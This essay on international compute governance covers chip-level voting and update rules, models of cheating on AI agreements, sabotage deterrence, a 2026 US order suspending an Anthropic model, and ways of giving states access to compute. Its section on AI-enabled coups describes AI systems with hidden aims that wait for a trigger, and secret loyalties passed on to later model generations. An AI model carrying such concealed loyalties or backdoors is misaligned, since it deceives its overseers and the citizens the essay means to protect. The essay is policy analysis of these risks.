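Aarne and Petrie give the number of votes needed to block an update as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. Suppose the United States and China have three votes each, the European Union has two and a group of smaller states has one, and an update needs seven of the nine votes. Blocking it takes 9 − 7 + 1 = 3 votes, so either the United States or China can block it alone, but no other member can. If the European Union refuses, the others still have the seven votes needed to approve it.

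| Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | Nobody |
| 7 | 3 | United States, China |
| 8 | 2 | United States, China, European Union |
| 9 | 1 | Every member |

A member with more votes does not necessarily have more power. When seven votes are needed, an update passes only if the United States, China and at least one of the other two members support it. The European Union therefore has no more influence with two votes than the smaller states have with one.

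Lowering the requirement from seven votes to six would remove both great powers' veto. The United States, the European Union and the smaller states could then pass a rule that slowed down Huawei's chips. Members could also vote together to make a leading developer share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, so a voting system would probably work much like unanimity among the largest members. States might accept being outvoted if they did not know who would be in the minority, but the United States and China can already guess who that would be.

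### Updates that expire

Compulsory updates keep chip owners from ignoring new rules, because a chip that misses an update locks. But if the approvers failed to agree on the next update, every chip would lock. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers extend the life of the current version.

It is difficult to decide how many signatures an extension should need. With three approvers, the possibilities are:

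| Signatures needed to extend | Who can hold the system hostage by refusing | Who can secretly extend old rules |
|---|---|---|
| One | Only all three together | Any one approver |
| Two | Any two together | Any two together |
| Three | Any one approver | Only all three together |

If an extension needs signatures from all three states, one could refuse to sign until the other two lifted their tariffs on its steel. The threat would be most credible from a state that had secretly defeated the controls on its own chips, because its data centres would keep running while everyone else's stopped.

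If one signature is enough, a state can cheat in a different way. Suppose all three approvers sign a stricter update. One of them then secretly signs a three-month extension of the old version and installs it in a hidden data centre. The chips there have a valid extension and cannot detect that a newer version exists, so they continue to allow uses that the new rules forbid.

Requiring two signatures prevents a single state from committing either abuse, but two allies could still do so together. If the three approvers were the United States, the European Union and China, China might reasonably see the arrangement as Western control.

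Chips could also attest to which version they are running and block any return to an older one. That would expose old software in declared data centres, but a state could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Another safeguard is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. This works only if no other copy of the key exists. As *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out, it is easy to show that a state signed something, but proving that it did not would probably take evidence from every device that holds its key.

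### A minimum that nobody can revoke

A baseline ruleset is a restrictive set of rules that a chip returns to when its current rules expire. It always permits some computation, and no approver can revoke that permission. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed it because compulsory updates might otherwise force owners to accept ever more intrusive rules.

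The baseline could permit any computation on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside. If it allowed 16 H100s, a university laboratory could keep working through a deadlock, but a 10²⁴ FLOP training run would take about three years. The baseline could also permit particular workloads at any scale, such as running a medical model that the approvers had permanently declared safe.

With a baseline, chips in hospitals and banks would keep running approved models during a deadlock. A deadlock would therefore do less damage, and a threat to cause one would be less effective. The approvers might even decide that a veto over research was desirable, because it would prevent anyone from developing more advanced AI without the consent of all the major powers. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would let others shut it out of frontier research indefinitely.

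The baseline's permanence is also its main weakness. If the code that measures cluster size contains a mistake, owners who benefit from it can decline to install the correction. Better training methods could have the same effect even if the code is correct, because developers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections. Petrie and colleagues add that a model may turn out to be dangerous long after its release, when nobody can withdraw the approval. These risks are a reason for a very modest baseline, which would offer less protection in a deadlock.

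A ratchet is a rule that lets restrictions loosen but never tighten. In the simplest version, updates are voluntary, so owners will install only those that give them more freedom. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet could suit a world that had just suffered a serious AI accident. Governments could begin by forbidding nearly all large computations on the new chips, then add exceptions as they learned which computations were safe. Owners would not have to fear stricter rules later, but governments could not tighten the rules if a new danger appeared or lower the computing limit as algorithms improved.

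Forbidding future rules that single out a particular state would be more useful, but nobody knows how to express such a ban in a form that a chip could check. For example, a rule against one chip design may be a genuine safety measure or an attack on the only country that uses the design.

States could avoid shared rule-making by making what Petrie and colleagues call binding commitments. A state would lock its own chips into a ruleset for, say, a year, and its rival would do the same after seeing proof of the lock. They could take turns locking part of their stock so that neither had to commit everything first. If both promised to renew three months before expiry, a missed renewal would give the other side three months' warning.

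### Verification or built-in rules

States in a verification-based agreement use chips to prove compliance and respond to violations by other means. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips will not run forbidden computations, and the approvers or voting members decide what to forbid.

Rules built into chips work even on smuggled chips and against terrorists who don't care about punishment. They also make it hard for a powerful state to leave the agreement suddenly, because it would first have to manufacture enough chips without the controls. Weaker states would therefore have a more lasting say than under an ordinary treaty.

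The greatest danger of a ruleset-based agreement is that one state alone escapes the rules. Suppose its engineers find a firmware flaw that lets them run anything on a million of their own chips, while every other state's chips still block large training runs. If the escaping state is an approver, then when the others find out, it can veto both changes to the rules and the update that would repair the flaw. The others could try to break the controls on their own chips, but that might take months.

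If one party violated a verification-based agreement, the others could start training as soon as they found out. This makes cheating less rewarding, but it also means the agreement could collapse suddenly. All parties would still have the chips to do what they had promised not to do, and they might rush to use them. A state could also hide chips and claim to have lost them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that these chips could require operating licences, and that the state could prove it had not issued any for them.

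Aarne and Petrie judge that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable overall. The main exception would be if a few hours of forbidden computation could give a state a decisive advantage or cause a catastrophe, because other states would respond too late. In April 2025 they did not find this very plausible. States could also combine the two approaches. Chips would refuse only the most dangerous training, and states would verify test results for other powerful models. A firmware flaw would then let a state escape fewer restrictions, but those would be the most important ones.

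### When cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when a state would keep its side of an agreement. Two equal powers can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each receives a value of 1. If one cheats, the other finds out and both race to build the most powerful AI. The model has three quantities:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for cooperation.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
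- P(W|D) is the probability that the state that cheats first wins, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing and catastrophe both have a value of 0, so only winning adds to the cheat's expected value. For that to happen, the world must avoid catastrophe and the cheat must come out ahead. Cooperation is stable if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Dividing both sides by the first two terms gives the highest chance of winning at which a state would still cooperate:

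P(W|D) < 1 ÷ [U(W) × (1 − P(doom))].

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the limit is 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74, so a state would need about a 74% chance of winning before it cheated. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 1 ÷ (2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.56. Two equal powers would each have a 50% chance of winning if the victim responded immediately, so a small head start could be enough to break the agreement.

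The choice between verification and built-in rules affects P(W|D), the chance that a state wins if it cheats. If that chance were 60% under verification and 80% under built-in rules, then at a limit of 74% verification would be stable, but built-in rules would not. The 60% and 80% figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how large a head start either kind of agreement would allow.

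The 10% risk comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. Aarne and Petrie also assume that an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than the average future. The result depends heavily on the value of winning, which is purely a judgement.

If the risk of doom is high enough, the model implies that a state should cooperate even if cheating guaranteed victory. Setting P(W|D) to 1 gives the condition P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W), or 33% when winning is worth 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie print the condition as P(doom) > 1/U(W), which would give 67%.) They regard the model's conclusion as unrealistic, because a state certain to win could slow down and reduce the danger.

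### Unequal rivals and shrinking time

Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes cooperation look more attractive than it is. Most governments would rather live under a rival's dominance than have everyone die. If defeat were worth 0.4 instead of 0, the limit of 0.74 would fall to about 0.65.

The result also depends on the assumption that both sides are equal. Suppose one state already has an 80% chance of winning an open race. With the first set of numbers, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, slightly more than the agreement, but only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 to the laggard. The laggard could therefore offer concessions, such as access to minerals or markets, to make up the leader's small loss and still benefit greatly. Without concessions, the leader would join only if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17%.

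The lagging state can also be the less cautious one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. In one of the paper's four possible "worlds", called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Their formulas show how much the leader and the laggard can differ in their willingness to pause. Suppose the winner takes everything, racing gives a large advantage over a state that pauses, and the leader would win nine times out of ten if both raced or both paused. The leader would pause even alone if catastrophe were about as bad as winning is good. The laggard would join the pause only if catastrophe were about 3.7 times as bad as winning is good, because it has little chance of winning unless it takes the risk. A promise to share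 the benefits could help by making defeat less bad.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It assumes that a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that slows down for safety therefore always loses security if its rival continues, so both race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Aarne and Petrie instead describe a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. The conclusions differ mostly because the paper's formula for security leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do. A government that took that harm seriously would have more reason to cooperate, but some governments may think mainly about their rivals.

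More participants could make an agreement harder to sustain. Roussel and colleagues also use a two-state model, but they expect, based on earlier research, that additional states would make a pause less feasible. A third state could break the agreement while the first two were watching each other, or stay outside it and catch up. A two-state model cannot show whether the other states would punish the third together or each leave the burden to others.

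The advantage from cheating can also grow during an agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines a leader and a follower six months behind who both stop improving their models while their computing power doubles every six months. The visible gap between the models would stay the same, but a follower that secretly resumed research later in the pause would catch up with the leader's frozen models faster, because it would have many more chips. It would need 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after one year, and 5.7 months if it resumed after two.

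A shorter response time requires more intensive monitoring. In Gan's example, a cheat gains 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if the leader catches it in time, compared with 2.5 for complying. A detection probability of *q* deters cheating if

3.2 − 2.2q ≤ 2.5,

which means that *q* must be at least 32%. This is enough to make cheating unattractive, but an attempt would still succeed about two times in three. The other side might well want more certainty than that if a single success could be disastrous.

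Maintaining even this level of deterrence costs more as the response time shrinks. In the main example, cooperation stops being worth the cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to almost 32 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from ever starting. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would take only 4.4 months to catch up, so deterring it would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring at the start.

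Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The mechanism seems sound, though, as long as extra chips speed up research. An agreement that freezes models but lets data centres grow should therefore either plan to strengthen monitoring each year or also limit the number of chips.

### Two kinds of guarantee

States that fear falling behind may want more than safety rules, because even a perfectly safe AI could let one country dominate the rest. Aarne and Petrie distinguish between guarantees that would preserve the balance of power and guarantees that would protect each state's sovereignty even if that balance changed.

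A balance-of-power guarantee keeps any major state from getting too far ahead. States could, for example, limit the computation used to train a model or the total capacity of their data centres. If they limited only training, a state with more chips could still run more copies of its models as research assistants, discover better algorithms and improve its models without exceeding the limit. A cap on total capacity would partly close this loophole, and states could check it by tracking chips, without guarantee processors.

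States could also agree to share their best models, encrypted so that they run only on sealed chips. This would prevent the recipient from removing a model's safeguards and the developer from later withdrawing access. Alternatively, states could agree to a mutual veto, in which each bloc could use operating licences to disable much of the other's computing power. Aarne and Petrie expect the threat to matter more than carrying it out, because it would give a lagging state leverage to ask for a slowdown or a share of the technology.

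A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader advance but bars it from threatening other states' independence. The leader might promise not to develop missile defences that could stop nuclear retaliation. This would reassure states with nuclear weapons and the allies they protect, but would do little for other states. A broader promise not to deploy powerful offensive weapons would cover those states too.

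Leading states, chiefly the United States on current figures for computing power, would generally prefer a sovereignty guarantee because they could keep most of the economic benefits of their lead. Lagging states, such as China, have reason to prefer a balance-of-power guarantee and to demand it early, while they still have military and economic leverage. If they accept a sovereignty guarantee and the leader later invents an unforeseen weapon, they may be too far behind to object.

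Sovereignty guarantees are also much harder to verify. An inspector can count chips, but would have to monitor a country's entire research system to rule out an unknown way of destroying submarines. Other states would therefore find these guarantees the hardest to trust, even though a leader would accept them most easily.

### Threatening sabotage

States that can destroy each other's data centres can veto each other's AI projects without an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. States would hold back from aggressive bids for dominance through AI because they would know that rivals would sabotage any such project before it succeeded.

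*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate. A state might start with cyberattacks or by secretly corrupting a rival's model, then destroy data centres or the factories that supply their chips. For deterrence to be stable, each side would need to see enough of the other's work and be able to disrupt it.

This approach could work without trusted chips, voting rules or a common institution. Defenders also argue that it takes account of what governments would do anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage projects that endangered their survival, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this tendency into a system of deterrence.

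Critics doubt that a rival would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this its central objection. Satellites can detect a gigawatt data centre but not a better algorithm. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, concludes that the original proposal would probably not provide effective or stable deterrence. It would work only if rivals could detect and interrupt some stage of progress early enough to prevent AI more intelligent than humans. Training across several sites also makes interruption harder.

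Miscalculation could be even more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that deterrence works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. A government that did not realise its new data centre had crossed a rival's red line might treat an attack on it as the start of a war. They also expect such deterrence to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will make dangerous projects easier. They concede that an unrestrained race would also increase the risk of escalation.

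More inspections could reduce the risk of miscalculation, but they would require much of the same verification as a treaty. The proposed mutual veto over chips has a similar purpose and would be much safer than bombing, because a state that had misunderstood its rival's actions could restore an operating licence the next day. The threat of sabotage would probably remain under any agreement, since chips and voting rules cannot stop a government from attacking a data centre.

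### Votes in proportion to investment

States could instead develop advanced AI together and share control of the project. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, by the research organisation Forethought, compares such a project to Intelsat, which governments created in the 1960s to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at about a human level. Forethought considers the comparison useful because AGI, like communications satellites, would have mainly commercial uses.

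Each Intelsat member invested in proportion to its use of the satellites, and its share determined its votes on the board. Members recalculated the shares every year, according to *Intelsat 12*, an online account of the organisation. The system began under interim arrangements in 1964 and did not come under full international management until 1980. Rivals should probably not count on having 16 years for a similar transition in AI.

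Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" whose two main aims are to hold a monopoly on developing AGI and to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found it, with the United States holding 52% of the votes. The project would distribute control over its computing power and model weights among its members.

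The second aim depends on how many votes a decision needs. With a simple majority, the United States could decide everything alone. With a two-thirds requirement, it could still block any decision but would need almost 15% of the votes from other members to pass one. An American president who wanted to misuse the project would then need foreign support, as long as members respected the voting rules and no single state could seize the data centres.

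If votes followed computing power as closely as Intelsat's followed satellite use, the balance would be worse. The United States has received about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, enough to pass a two-thirds vote alone. China, with around 9% of the world total, could not block anything. Weighted voting gives a leader a reason to join because it preserves the leader's advantage, but a rival might refuse for the same reason. Forethought does not claim that a multilateral project is the best approach, or that the Intelsat model is clearly better than alternatives such as the physics laboratory CERN.

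A joint project would also need a way to stop training outside it. Chips with built-in rules could do that, but then China would have to accept rules from an organisation it had not joined, or become an approver with a veto. When its lead is largest, the leading state will have the least reason to give up control, and the others will have the least to offer in return. It is still unclear how to design an agreement that a leader would sign early and could not escape once it no longer needed the others' consent.

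## Protection and access for those who do not hold the controls

An agreement among the leading powers would protect those powers first. Most countries would have no veto over it, nor would the companies that rent chips or the people who use the models running on them. These groups face different dangers, so a safeguard that helps one may do little for another.

| Group | What a controller could do to them | Safeguards that would help most |
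|---|---|---|
| States with little compute | Cut off chips, cloud services or models in an unrelated dispute | Published grounds for refusal, advance notice, and chips at home that nobody abroad can stop |
| Firms and researchers under a controlling government | Delay their work, favour a rival, punish criticism or collect trade secrets | Written reasons, a fast appeal and expiry dates |
| Citizens | Monitor their computing, or use AI to rule without needing their cooperation | Warrants, exemptions for small computers, and several independent holders of advanced AI |

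### States with little compute

A state that owns few chips depends on foreign governments for new ones and on foreign companies for rented computing power and the best models. A controller could cut off any of these over a tariff dispute or a vote at the United Nations. It could also do harm by taking a year to process a licence, because the chips would arrive when other countries had faster ones.

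*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) reports that even in France, a rich US ally, the AI Commission thought President Biden's 2023 order on AI would strengthen "American dominance" by slowing foreign developers. France can retaliate through the European Union, but Kenya has no comparable leverage.

Published criteria would let a government know in advance what could make it lose its supply. A notice period of, say, six months, with an exception for proven diversion, would give hospitals and banks time to move to another provider. But a controller can break both promises. Chips on a state's own territory that need no foreign operating licence would keep working even if it did. The controller could not stop a dangerous training run on those chips without local help, so it would probably accept them only for small clusters or for uses it had permanently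 approved, as under a baseline ruleset.

### Firms and researchers: the order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The order came from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also licenses chip exports. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time a government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

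Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It had to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that Anthropic may have had only 90 minutes to comply. Because the company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

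Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had uncovered only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. The government published no evidence that outsiders could use to check either account.

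The order's legal grounds were also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China, although the order covered all foreigners. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. BIS had also long classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

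The department eased the order in stages. In late June, Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had allowed the release of Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", and DW described the first recipients as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated in private, so other companies could not learn from the settlement what the government would require of them.

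Other companies adjusted anyway. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in early July the government reportedly approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that together these steps amount to compulsory licensing, even though an executive order of 2 June had promised a voluntary framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October the government still had not published the framework and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

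The order of 2 June also did not define a "trusted partner". Responding to a leaked draft, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) had warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that officials could pick winners when selecting partners, though they thought the security benefits were worth this risk. The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but voters might never find out under a secret framework.

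The Atlantic Council's analysis recommends that the government publish its criteria, make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it suspends a public model, and send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewal. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the Fable case, which ended after 19 days. Anthropic would have gained more from the written finding and an appeal, because it could have contested the evidence in the first week.

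The analysis also proposes separating evaluation from enforcement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests frontier models for the government, would review safety, and BIS could act only on the Center's written findings. Companies might then stop volunteering test results that could lead to a ban, so the grounds for review should not depend on voluntary disclosure.

### Citizens: from control of compute to entrenched rule

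The gravest danger to citizens is that the holders of advanced AI might no longer need them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in a state, including an established democracy. It describes three risk factors: AI workers loyal only to their leaders, secret loyalties built into AI systems, and exclusive access to AI with dangerous abilities. Control over compute is one way to obtain exclusive access. Starting from compute, the argument has five premises:

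1. Whoever controls compute can decide who has large amounts of advanced AI.
2. Advanced AI will surpass the best human experts at skills that help to seize power, such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.
3. AI can replace the soldiers, officials and workers on whom every ruler now depends.
4. Nobody else will have comparable AI, or discover the plan in time to stop it.
5. Once in power, the group can use AI to stay there.

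The first premise holds best when a plan needs very many copies of a model. Someone who needs only a few can run an open-weight model on a small cluster.

For the second, Forethought estimates that an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system by 2030, if each copy used computation as efficiently as a human brain. A copy that never rests works 8,760 hours a year, about five times as many as a full-time employee, so the company would have the labour of 5 to 50 billion full-time employees. This estimate depends largely on the efficiency assumption. In April 2025 Forethought acknowledged that the necessary abilities were far beyond those of existing systems. AI systems' hacking abilities have advanced quickly since then, and in June 2026 the American government treated a model's cyber abilities as grounds for an emergency order.

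The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Even dictators need people to carry out orders, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A head of state could insist that military robots obey him, and their developers could leave unclear what the robots should do if an order is illegal. Or a chief executive could tell the company's AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. Researchers have already built models whose aims stay hidden until a trigger appears. But armies and ministries replace people slowly, and those who remain can still refuse. Forethought replies that a few battalions have been enough for past coups, so a plotter might need to automate only part of an army.

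Compute controls matter most to the fourth premise. If several developers have similar models, they can check each other's systems for secret loyalties and help a government defend itself. A faction that held the signing key for operating licences could disable those developers' chips just when the government needed their help. A state that held the key could also disable its foreign rivals' chips.

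The fifth premise is the most speculative. A ruler with enough AI workers could ignore strikes and discard even close allies, and might also come to rule other countries if no foreign AI could match the ruler's. But the AI systems would have to stay loyal for decades, and nuclear-armed foreign states would have to let this happen.

If each of the five premises had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of entrenched rule would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The figure is only an illustration, but a 3% chance of permanent dictatorship would justify considerable effort. Halving the probability of any one premise would halve the overall chance, so compute rules could help without solving the whole problem.

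### The danger without public controls

A company could attempt any of this even if governments had no control over compute. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, and their chief executives can direct more of it than almost any head of government. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the most likely source of secret loyalties. Abolishing government controls would therefore still leave citizens exposed to control by companies.

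Public control does not necessarily restrain these companies either. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that discretion over "trusted partners" strengthens both the White House and the leading firms, which can use their official status to keep smaller competitors out. A government and a few companies could then abuse their power together.

Protection depends on which power the public holds. Requiring companies to report how they use their compute would help legislators and auditors notice a large secret project, without letting officials shut down anyone's chips. Forethought recommends such disclosure. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. It advises against a single centralised AI project unless other risks make one necessary.

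The risk of abuse is therefore a good reason to oppose a worldwide off switch controlled by one party, but little reason to oppose chip registries or reporting duties. Someone who expects a single uncontrolled training run to cause a catastrophe might accept the switch anyway, which would make the safeguards on its use more important.

### Safeguards in the rules themselves

Sastry and colleagues list five guardrails for compute controls. They say governments should exempt small-scale AI and all non-AI computing, use methods that protect privacy, and impose controls in advance only for risks that justify them. Governments should also revisit the list of controlled technologies and provide substantive and procedural protections.

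Exemptions protect the most people with the fewest drawbacks. Rules that began at 16 H100s, the registration threshold Scher and colleagues propose, would not affect home computers or most university laboratories. But if algorithms keep improving fivefold a year, in two years 16 H100s will be able to do what takes 400 today, and regulators will want to lower the threshold. The legislature should set it itself, so that an agency cannot gradually extend its authority to everyone's computer.

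If only data-centre chips carry hardware controls, no government can use those controls to disable someone's phone or gaming computer. Volunteers could still train models on consumer graphics cards, but their runs are so much smaller than frontier runs that this gap seems worth accepting for now.

Privacy-preserving checks should reveal whether a training run crossed a threshold and little else. Bernabei and colleagues would exclude training data from the checks but suggest that chips might collect snapshots of a model's weights. Anyone who obtained a snapshot could copy the model, so collecting them would be a mistake unless they stayed encrypted on the developer's premises. Even basic usage records can show when a company is about to release a product. The law should bar officials from using these records for anything except enforcing the compute rule, and should require police to get a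 warrant before searching them.

Periodic review works best when a rule expires unless the government renews it. Otherwise, officials have little reason to remove old chips from the control list. They must also be able to use the review to tighten a rule as algorithms improve.

An appeal has to be fast, and the person bringing it needs to know the reasons for the decision. If an enforcer suspects a catastrophic training run, it could act first and defend its decision before a judge within days. Refusing a chip licence is usually less urgent, so the hearing can come first.

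### Constraints in American law

American agencies need authority from Congress, and export law gives BIS little power over an American company that trains a model at home with American staff. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic and political importance. A general licensing requirement for large training runs would therefore probably need a new statute. BIS has much firmer authority over chip exports. Its November rule on rented computing power regulates the supply and use of the chips, which avoids the question of whether remote access is an export.

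The First Amendment, which protects free speech, may limit rules on models more than rules on chips. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set a precedent in 1965, when it required film censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves and prove their case there. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) finds that the court's rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

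These limits may lead a government to regulate chips instead, where it has more freedom. But a chip licence can also restrict speech if officials grant it only to companies whose models avoid certain political views.

Privacy law is unsettled too. In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to help it break into a terrorist suspect's iPhone, and Apple resisted. Before a court could decide, the FBI paid someone else to break in. Bernabei and colleagues point out that this left open whether the government can compel a company to help in this way. Makers of AI chips could face the same question if officials demanded access to a security feature for some new purpose.

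Courts can also be slow and inconsistent when a government cites national security. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so challengers have to argue that it exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge in California found in August that this was retaliation for public criticism. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon a month later. In October, Law360 reported that Anthropic had asked that court to reconsider, which left the dispute unresolved after seven months in an industry where models become outdated within a year.

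### Ways to give others access

Safeguards against losing access are of little use to those who have none. The main proposals for providing access differ in who could later take it away.

| Way of giving access | What the recipient gets | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| National compute programme | Time on chips that its own state owns | The state; nobody abroad if the chips have no remote controls |
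| Pooled facility | A share of time on machines several states paid for | The host state, or the members under their agreement |
| Commons | Computing time under rules the users make | The users; also the owner of the machines, if they only borrow them |
| Guaranteed access to a hosted model | Answers from a model on someone else's servers | The developer and its government |
| Open weights | A copy of the model | Nobody, once the recipient has downloaded it |
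| *Chips for Peace* | Benefits in exchange for following safety rules | The supplying states |

The American National AI Research Resource and EuroHPC, which pools supercomputers among European countries, give researchers time on publicly funded machines. Officials may decline to renew a researcher's allocation, even though the state that owns the chips has a lasting right to use them. A pooled facility gives small states more computing power for their money, but the host country can stop everyone else's work. Members could reduce this risk by placing machines in several countries and writing each member's share into a treaty.

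*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proposes a third option based on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations. Where this management lasted, users could help change the rules, monitors answered to the users, and penalties grew with the seriousness of the offence. Most compute controls have none of these features. Graduated penalties would be easy to add, since a cloud company can slow an account before closing it.

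A compute commons is harder to sustain than a shared dataset, because an hour of computing time that one member uses is unavailable to the others, and somebody has to buy the chips. BigScience, an international collaboration, trained an open language model on supercomputer time that public bodies had granted. Its members could govern the model, but they had no lasting right to the machines.

Guaranteed access to a hosted model costs the recipient least and is the easiest to withdraw. Tech Policy Press explains that the user of a hosted model gets access to a capability but never possesses the technology. Anthropic's customers abroad lost access to Fable 5 within hours, and a promise from Anthropic could not have prevented it. A developer could instead place encrypted weights on sealed chips in the recipient's country, but this would give the recipient a lasting right only if the chips could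 keep running without renewed permission from abroad.

Foreign developers used the shutdown to promote their own models. Lawfare reports that the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released an open-weight model the next day and advertised its borderless access. Japan's Sakana promised that its model offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Such models take much longer than a day to build, so the order can have affected only their timing and marketing. Open weights are the most durable form of access on the list, but they stay available even if the model turns out to be dangerous, and anyone who has them still needs chips to run them.

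In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe proposed an exchange in which the United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and keep outsiders from undercutting these commitments, partly by withholding chips. He modeled it on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Bernabei and colleagues count 11 years between the first American plan for international nuclear control and a working agency.

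For a state with little compute, a deal that provides benefits for following rules would be better than export controls that offer nothing in return. But the deal works only if suppliers can withhold those benefits from a state that breaks the rules, so access cannot be fully secure. If the suppliers alone judged compliance, they could also punish a state for an unrelated disagreement. Access would be closer to a right if an independent panel judged compliance, suppliers could withhold benefits only on a short list of grounds, and supply continued during disputes.

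Even a country that owns its chips outright would lose about 60% of its share of the world's compute each year if it received no new ones and global compute kept growing at the current pace. A lasting right to compute would therefore have to include a share of future production, which suppliers have little reason to promise unconditionally. States could divide access into a guaranteed minimum for medicine, education and small-scale research, and a larger conditional share for frontier work. They would still have to agree on the size of the minimum, who could cut off the rest, and how to prevent them from using that power for other ends.
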